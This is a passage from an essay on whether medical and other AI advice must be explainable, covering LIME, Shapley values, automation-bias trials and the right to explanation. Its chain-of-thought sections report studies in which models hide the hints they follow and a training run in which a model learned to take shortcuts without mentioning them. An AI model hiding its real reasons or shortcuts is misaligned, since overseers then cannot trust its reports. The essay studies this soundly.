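A doctor can learn from LIME roughly which entries in a patient's record raised or lowered the result for similar patients. But LIME's simple model may imitate the opaque model poorly, and some of the altered records it is fitted to may describe impossible patients, such as a 20-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. The opaque model's output for such a record means little but still affects the explanation. The explanation also depends on how quickly the weight π(z) falls as records become less similar to the patient's, which someone has to choose.

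### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Hsieh and colleagues used for the Tainan networks, come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) is the best-known version for machine learning. The calculation starts with a reference patient, changes one input at a time to the real patient's value, and records how much the output changes at each step. An input's effect can depend on the order in which the inputs are changed, so the method averages that effect over every possible order.

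The resulting values always add up to the difference between the system's output for the real patient and its output for the reference patient. The Tainan system's 24 inputs can be ordered in more than 6 × 10²³ ways, so software has to use a sample of the orders or a mathematical shortcut.

### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two models each use two yes/no findings, raised troponin and low blood pressure. Model A raises the alarm only if both are present, and Model B raises it if either is. A patient has both findings, so both models raise the alarm. The table gives the Shapley values relative to a reference patient with neither finding, with an alarm counted as 1 and no alarm as 0.

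| | Model A (needs both) | Model B (needs either) |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin changes first | troponin adds 0, blood pressure adds 1 | troponin adds 1, blood pressure adds 0 |
| Blood pressure changes first | blood pressure adds 0, troponin adds 1 | blood pressure adds 1, troponin adds 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| If troponin were normal | no alarm | alarm |

Now suppose the laboratory reports that it mixed up the troponin samples. The doctor will want to know whether the alarm still stands without that result. It does in Model B but not in Model A, yet the Shapley chart is the same for both.

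Each model gives a separate output for each of four combinations of findings, and two numbers can't record all four. The arithmetic is correct, so the problem isn't low fidelity in the usual sense. The explanation also depends on the choice of reference patient. If that patient already has raised troponin, the explanation for Model A gives all the credit to blood pressure, while the one for Model B gives no credit to either finding.

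LIME can distinguish the two models, depending on its settings. If all four combinations count equally, it also gives each finding a weight of 0.5 in both models. If a combination counts half as much for each finding that differs from the patient's, each finding's weight is about 0.67 in Model A and 0.33 in Model B. But a doctor who sees only one of these charts would have to know the setting to interpret the weights.

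The reliable way to tell whether the troponin entry affected the advice is to change it and rerun the model. This is easy when the doctor already knows which entry to doubt. Searching for combinations that matter is harder, because 24 inputs make 276 pairs.

Even a perfect explanation of the model would not explain the patient's illness. A Shapley chart for the pneumonia model could correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but that would not mean asthma protects patients.

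### The case against requiring explanations

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should not make explanations a strict requirement for medical AI. They point out that a typical post hoc explanation relies on a simpler algorithm, which can't copy the black box perfectly or the two would be identical. Users may therefore gain only what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the system works.

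They add that explanations can be unstable, since changing a few pixels in an image may produce a quite different explanation. Explanations may also hinder an investigation after a mistake, because they only approximate what drove the decision. If developers could sell only systems that a simple explanation approximates well, they might have to give up accuracy in fields such as image recognition and genetics.

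The argument about imperfect copies is weaker than it sounds. A doctor needs the explanation to hold for one patient, and a simple formula can be accurate for that patient and similar patients even if it fails elsewhere. The argument also applies better to LIME than to Shapley values, which software can calculate by rerunning the black box itself. Models A and B raise a more serious problem, because their explanation is exact and the doctor still can't tell from it what to do about the mixed-up samples.

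Babic and colleagues' alternative would help with that. They suggest letting users request the system's output for altered inputs, and they want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials that show how a device performs when its intended users operate it. They make an exception for allocating scarce treatment. If a system's predictions decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair.

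Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* the same year, calling current explainable AI a "false hope". They argue that its methods are unlikely to give doctors trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation in diverse populations is a better safeguard. But Ghassemi still sees some use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

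Imperfect explanations are more useful to an auditor than to a doctor because the auditor can treat them as leads to check. If Shapley values for thousands of pneumonia patients repeatedly indicated that asthma lowered the predicted risk, an auditor could change the asthma entry in those records, rerun the model and ask doctors whether the pattern made sense. A false lead would waste the auditor's time, but the chest-pain doctor has one patient and may have to act on the explanation within minutes.

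*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation methods against experts who question their reliability and their place in guidelines and standards. Babic and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also accept that researchers can use explanations to form hypotheses and improve a system. But auditing a system, or repairing it as with the pneumonia model, is work for developers and hospitals, and does not require giving the doctor an explanation with each result.

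### Reasons that language models write

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, often as a *chain of thought*, step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model uses what it has already written to produce the next word. But things the model never writes down may also influence the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that in a faithful account, each step should make a difference to the answer, the answer should depend on the stated reasons, and every important cause should be included, though unimportant details may be left out. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but they relax this condition because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. They used a language model to classify 1,000 research papers about chain of thought, and it labelled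 14 of the 35 medical papers as relying on the chain of thought as a true account of how a model worked.

Researchers can't easily see what caused a model's answer, so many of them introduce a cause and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

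Suppose a referral note says the patient with chest pain "probably has indigestion", and a language model rates the patient low risk because of the note but cites only the normal troponin result. The doctor, who has also read the note, may think the model has independently confirmed what the note says.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or more varied models with publicly available weights. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of cases, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, as measured by a keyword count. A doctor who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain because Young found that three ways of classifying the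 same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to reconsider an option, and the reasons it then writes might settle the answer. An explanation that left out the professor would be incomplete but not fabricated. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Models that reason at length before answering did better but were still not entirely faithful.

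### What happens when training rewards the right words

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

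In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably taught the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Google's run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but the result matters for an interpretability requirement. If a regulator approved language models whose written reasons looked medically respectable, vendors would have an incentive to train models to write such reasons, and they could do so without changing what produced the advice.

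### Tests on medical questions

Three 2026 studies tested the reasoning that AI models gave for their answers to medical exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

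Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions. In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts in support. It changed its answer when the researchers removed the heart defect, but not when they removed the facial features. Across all the models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

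A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that many stated reasons are rationalisations, although both studies interpret it that way. In Model B, when a patient has both findings, removing either one leaves the alarm on, even though both are reasons for it. A question that contains several clues to the same disease can work the same way. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can't detect such combinations, so their 10% is a minimum.

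Bolla and colleagues also found that removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers on average, but only 21.2% of right ones. They call this a paradox and suspect that the models reach right answers through shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that right answers are often supported by several clues, while wrong ones change more easily. Their finding that cited concepts mattered more on hard questions fits either explanation. It also fits the view, which Barez and colleagues discuss, that models depend more on written steps when they can't solve a problem without them.

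Afolabi and colleagues report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. They compare the share of wrong answers that removals corrected with the share of right answers made wrong. The models initially got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so a few corrections make up a large share. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

The researchers' hint test provides stronger evidence. When they added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Claude still followed the wrong hints about as often as the others. Real patient records, though, are more likely to contain subtler influences than an explicit statement of the answer.

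In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in questions and checked whether the models' answers and written reasoning changed too. In one example, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B kept discussing the acute illness and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

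Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not itself a fault here. It is more worrying that the reasoning did not mention the new detail. That omission may not be a fault if the detail was irrelevant, but it is one in the mountain-sickness example, where the reasoning described a different illness from the one in the question. The rate varied from 26% to 96% between models. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the study shows that the problem can occur in medicine, but not how common it is in the best current systems.

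### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also compare a language model's stated reasoning with its internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined several parallel calculations, including a memorised pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right, and the schoolbook method would have produced it too, but the model had not used that method.

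Researchers can test whether some internal activity matters by removing it, or replacing it with activity from another question, and seeing whether the answer changes. These tests get closer to the cause than the written explanation does, but the detailed methods are slow and hard to apply to large models. Quicker methods often show only that some activity accompanies an answer, not that it produces the answer. Removing one route may also have no effect because another takes over, as with Model B.

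The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that measured how far a model's written reasoning differed from its internal processing. A hospital that buys a language model therefore can't yet rely on published clinical tests to show that the model's explanations reflect how it reached its advice.

### A faithful account and a checkable argument

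A stated reason can be useful even if it is not how the model reached its advice. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that gets a diagnosis right by copying it from similar cases in its training data, but justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification may still be a good argument for the diagnosis even though it doesn't describe what the model did, and a doctor can check it against the patient's record and the textbook.

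In mathematics, an explanation that people can check is often enough. If a model's output states that a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm, and includes the calculation of the third side, √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm, anyone can verify the result. How the model found the answer doesn't matter, because no omitted fact could make a valid proof wrong.

A medical argument can be correct in every detail and still leave out something important. "The troponin is normal and the vital signs are stable, so the risk is low" may omit the patient's worrying description of the pain. The doctor can check each stated fact, but also has to think of what is missing. Such an argument is therefore most useful to someone who has the patient's full record and knows enough to notice an omission. It helps least when the result depends on subtle patterns in a scan, because the text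 may offer no reason that anyone can check.

This is another reason to doubt premise 3, that people need to know the basis of the advice to tell when it is wrong. If the chest-pain doctor can confirm from the record that the patient should be admitted, it hardly matters whether the model gave its actual reasons or better ones. The doctor can adopt the argument and take responsibility for it, as they would with an argument from a colleague or a textbook. But Barez and colleagues warn that a good argument for a correct answer may lead doctors to trust the model too much and may hide a systematic error that will matter for other patients.

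A language model might generate the explanation that April has managed fewer people than the other applicants. Herbert could check this against the applications and find it true and relevant. But if April's postcode had in fact determined the ranking, this sound argument would help to hide the discrimination.

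## Whether explanations help people catch bad advice

An explanation might lead Herbert to question a discriminatory ranking or make him more confident in it. Premise 4, that interpretability gives the responsible person usable access, depends on which effect is more common, and experiments can help determine that.

### Measuring reliance instead of trust

Many studies ask people how much they trust or understand a system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a survey in which clinicians from several specialties rated heat maps highly on both. Such a survey can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong result. An experiment can't show this either if the advice is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants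 saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree more often would have made them more accurate.

A better test gives people both right and wrong advice and counts how often they accept each. An explanation that helps people judge the advice makes them accept more of the right advice, less of the wrong advice, or both. An explanation that only persuades makes them accept more of both. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the adviser is right 90% of the time. If a persuasive explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice, their accuracy rises by 9 points from the right advice and falls by 1 from the wrong advice. They are 8 points more accurate overall, although they catch fewer errors. Higher average accuracy is therefore weak evidence for premise 4.

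Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might use a doubtful result to decide which test to order next. That is a good reason to measure other things too, but the acceptance of wrong advice still matters most for premise 4, because the chest-pain doctor's liability depends on whether they accept a wrong "low risk" rating.

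### A simple model with visible workings

The strict form of the requirement calls for an interpretable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how such a model works helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment.

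Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, even though following the model would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination, so its price was far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, yet in the first experiment they corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, which used prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

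Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who had seen them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants in a short note that the apartment was unusual. This nearly eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights but did not make seeing them an advantage.

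The participants were not professionals, and the experiments included only two unusual apartments. An experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms immediately. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that people who can follow a model will notice when it is wrong.

### Explanations that persuade

In many early experiments, people made better decisions when the AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, participants identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone managed 87%. An explanation could raise accuracy in such an experiment simply by making people agree with the AI more often.

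Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimated probability of being right. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

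On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw the AI's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores alone on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would be expected if the explanations persuaded people to accept the answer.

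On the book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have learned from the AI's obvious mistakes to be more careful. Few participants on any task seem to have used explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of written comments, only 17 people, about 5% of those coded for their use of explanations, described doing so.

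### Automation bias among doctors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but it can also occur in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. In that study, correct AI support made participants far more likely to decide accurately, but incorrect support made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

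*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it was. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to rely on the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

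| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience barely affected accuracy when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The figures don't show how often hospital radiologists accept bad advice, since real systems may make different errors at a different rate.

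Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

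Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. The other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. The second group scored 14.0 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three faulty ones averaged about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it. The trial also did not compare advice with and without explanations.

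### Explanations in medical experiments

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues made that comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with sudden respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Each participant was asked to diagnose two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

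| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73.0% accuracy that clinicians achieved without AI. With heat maps, clinicians recovered only about 2 of the 11 points they lost to the biased advice, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is still possible. There was also no sign that the heat maps made the biased advice more persuasive, unlike the explanations in Bansal's experiment.

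One biased model rated pneumonia likely in patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, infer that the model was responding to age, and decide that age alone was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence stating that the patient's age had raised the estimate would have made the first two steps unnecessary.

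The 2026 review of medical imaging also describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

Explanations written in sentences have produced a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

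Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But GPT-4 was also right more often when asked to reason step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the short answer), so part of the benefit may come from better advice.

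The rates at which radiologists followed GPT-4 give a more direct test:

| What the radiologist saw | Followed right diagnosis, sound explanation | Followed right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Followed wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

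Radiologists avoided wrong diagnoses much more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five, but no more often than with the short answer. They also followed a right diagnosis at least as often when the reasoning behind it was faulty as when it was sound, which suggests that they weren't judging the advice mainly by its reasoning. These comparisons involve few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong about only four of the 20 with step-by-step reasoning and five with the short answer.

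In the study's other analyses, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the short answer when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format. The trial therefore supports giving radiologists reasoned advice, but is weaker evidence that reasoning helps them catch errors.

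### When people can check an explanation

Two members of Bansal's team, Fok and Weld, later argued that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. On this view, checking the explanation must take less work than solving the case from scratch, and wrong answers must be likely to fail the check.

A quoted guideline can meet both conditions. If an AI adviser recommends discharge and quotes the rule it relies on, the doctor can confirm that the rule exists and covers this patient. Marking a small nodule on a scan can also help, because a radiologist who overlooked it may then recognise it at once.

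Highlighted words in a beer review are quick to check but don't reliably expose an error. A negative review may contain several positive words, and highlighting them makes the wrong answer look reasonable. The arguments in the logic questions also make wrong answers look reasonable, because the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option. A Shapley chart may be harder to check. To judge whether it is right to attribute 30% of a patient's rating to troponin, a doctor would need to know how much troponin should have counted, and working that out may be as hard as assessing the patient without the chart.

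This account also explains why seeing the weights didn't help with the apartment prices. To catch the mistake from the formula, participants had to notice the unusual number of bathrooms and then realise that the model treated the third bathroom like any other. The note about the unusual apartment helped them with the first step. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users deferred more to AI as its output became harder to corroborate, which also fits this account.

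Reassurances are harder to check than warnings. A radiologist can check a suspected tumour by looking at its location, but can confirm "no tumour" only by reading the whole scan. The chest-pain doctor has the same problem with the "low risk" rating. The rating would be easier to check if the adviser listed the dangerous conditions it had considered and the evidence against each, though the doctor would still have to think of what the list left out.

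Checking an explanation also takes time. The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer's trial averaged 189 words, three times the length of the short answers. A doctor can read that much for one difficult scan, but with a full waiting room may read only the last line. Even a good explanation can do little except persuade a doctor who has no time to check it.

Doctors can sometimes get a useful warning without an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher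 than the group that saw only the recommendations.

The traffic light gave no information about how ChatGPT had reached its advice, so the result is evidence against premise 3, that people need access to the basis of advice to tell when it is wrong. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figures. The errors may also have been easy for the three rating models to detect, since the researchers had planted them. Language models can share a misconception, in which case the traffic light might be green for wrong advice.

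### From experiments to hospitals

Most randomised studies of doctors using language models have relied on written cases instead of live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Doctors working from a written case can't examine the patient, ask another question or wait for the next blood test. They may therefore rely on the AI more than they would in a hospital, where other information could reveal its mistakes.

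Errors are also far more common in these experiments. In the two trials with ChatGPT, half the recommendations were wrong by design, whereas fewer than 1 in 500 patients the Tainan system rated low risk were having heart attacks. A participant who finds one error may be suspicious by the next one. A hospital doctor might see hundreds of correct ratings before a dangerous one and would probably be less vigilant by then.

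Participants in these experiments faced no risk of being sued. Fear of liability might make doctors check more carefully, but it could also make them defer to the AI, since mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality that the AI had caught. The experiments were also too short to show whether doctors who use a system for a long time learn where it tends to fail or lose the skills they need to check it.

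*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from real consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and found no systematic difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians apparently did not copy the chatbot's assessments. But the study didn't measure how they responded to wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

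### Reviewing an adviser that is usually better

Human review is hardest when the adviser outperforms the reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

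People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. Working alone, people identified 81% of the birds correctly, and with the AI they identified 90%. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

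*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer analysis that covers generative AI, including language models, and used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. That may be because written reasons are easier to check than heat maps, but the same pattern would appear if explanations persuaded people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish causes.

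The earlier calculation about disagreements shows why reviewing a better adviser is difficult. If the doctor is still right 80% of the time but the adviser is right 98% of the time instead of 90%, again with independent errors, only the adviser is right in 19.6% of cases and only the doctor in 1.6%. The doctor is therefore right in only about 1 of every 13 disagreements. If the doctor overrides a share h of the adviser's errors and a share f of its correct answers in these cases, review improves accuracy only if

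1.6h > 19.6f, or h > 12.25f.

To raise the share of correct answers, an explanation would have to make the doctor more than 12 times as likely to override the adviser when it is wrong as when it is right. For an adviser that is right only 90% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 2.25. If catching a wrong answer does ten times as much good as overriding a right one does harm, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough even for the more accurate adviser. Reviewing a very accurate adviser's reassurances can therefore be worthwhile when a wrong one would be dangerous, even if review lowers the share of correct answers.

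Doctors who underuse a good adviser also lose some of its benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians assessed written cases with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access had a median score of 76%, those without it had a median of 74%, and the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Persuasive explanations might have raised the physicians' scores, but only by making them defer to the model more often. That would help patients, but it would not make the physicians more likely to notice when the model was wrong.

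Some writers conclude that doctors should stop reviewing such systems. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors, human correction is likely to make its performance worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the four rely partly on the 2024 meta-analysis and acknowledge that most of the medical evidence comes from simulations. It also reports that one co-author runs an AI health company and another invests in that company and in OpenAI.

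John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied that physicians have to stay involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Patients' wishes are a reason to keep a doctor responsible, but they don't make the doctor better at finding the model's errors.

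Doctors may contribute more by doing a different part of the work than by repeating what the adviser does. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results where people and AI divided a task, though this finding is also exploratory. In the chest-pain case, the doctor is unlikely to improve on the Tainan networks by reweighing the same 24 inputs. But the doctor can examine the patient and ask about the pain, which is not one of those inputs.

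## The reasons owed to patients, defendants and loan applicants

A doctor who discharges a patient with chest pain may have to tell the patient why. People affected by a decision often have a claim to reasons, and a doctor, judge or lender can't pass on reasons they don't have. This argument for requiring interpretability is separate from the argument from responsibility, which concerns what professionals need to decide well. It could succeed even if explanations never helped a professional catch an error.

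### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people have a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. One of her examples is a complex and secret model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. The ratings influenced decisions about whom to fire, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

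Vredenburgh argues that the right to explanation protects *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. This includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to satisfy them and getting mistakes corrected. She thinks powerful institutions that people can't avoid are fair only if people can do these things. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to obey the law. She concludes that people have a right to explanations because self-advocacy depends on explanations and the burden they impose is tolerable.

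These explanations state the main rules, the reasons for them, and what people can generally do to get a better result, but they need not trace the calculation. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, the algorithm would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those with no income, and might issue a false debt notice. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the computer had processed their own case.

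Vredenburgh would therefore let an institution use a complex model if simpler rules describe the model's behaviour well enough. But where the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out an opaque procedure if people had no opportunity to learn how to satisfy it. Sentencing seems to be such a case. Her argument fits medicine less well, because patients don't plan their lives around satisfying the Tainan networks. They mainly need to correct mistakes and make sure the treatment suits their priorities.

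### Grounds for a challenge

Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to protect them. They accept rare exceptions.

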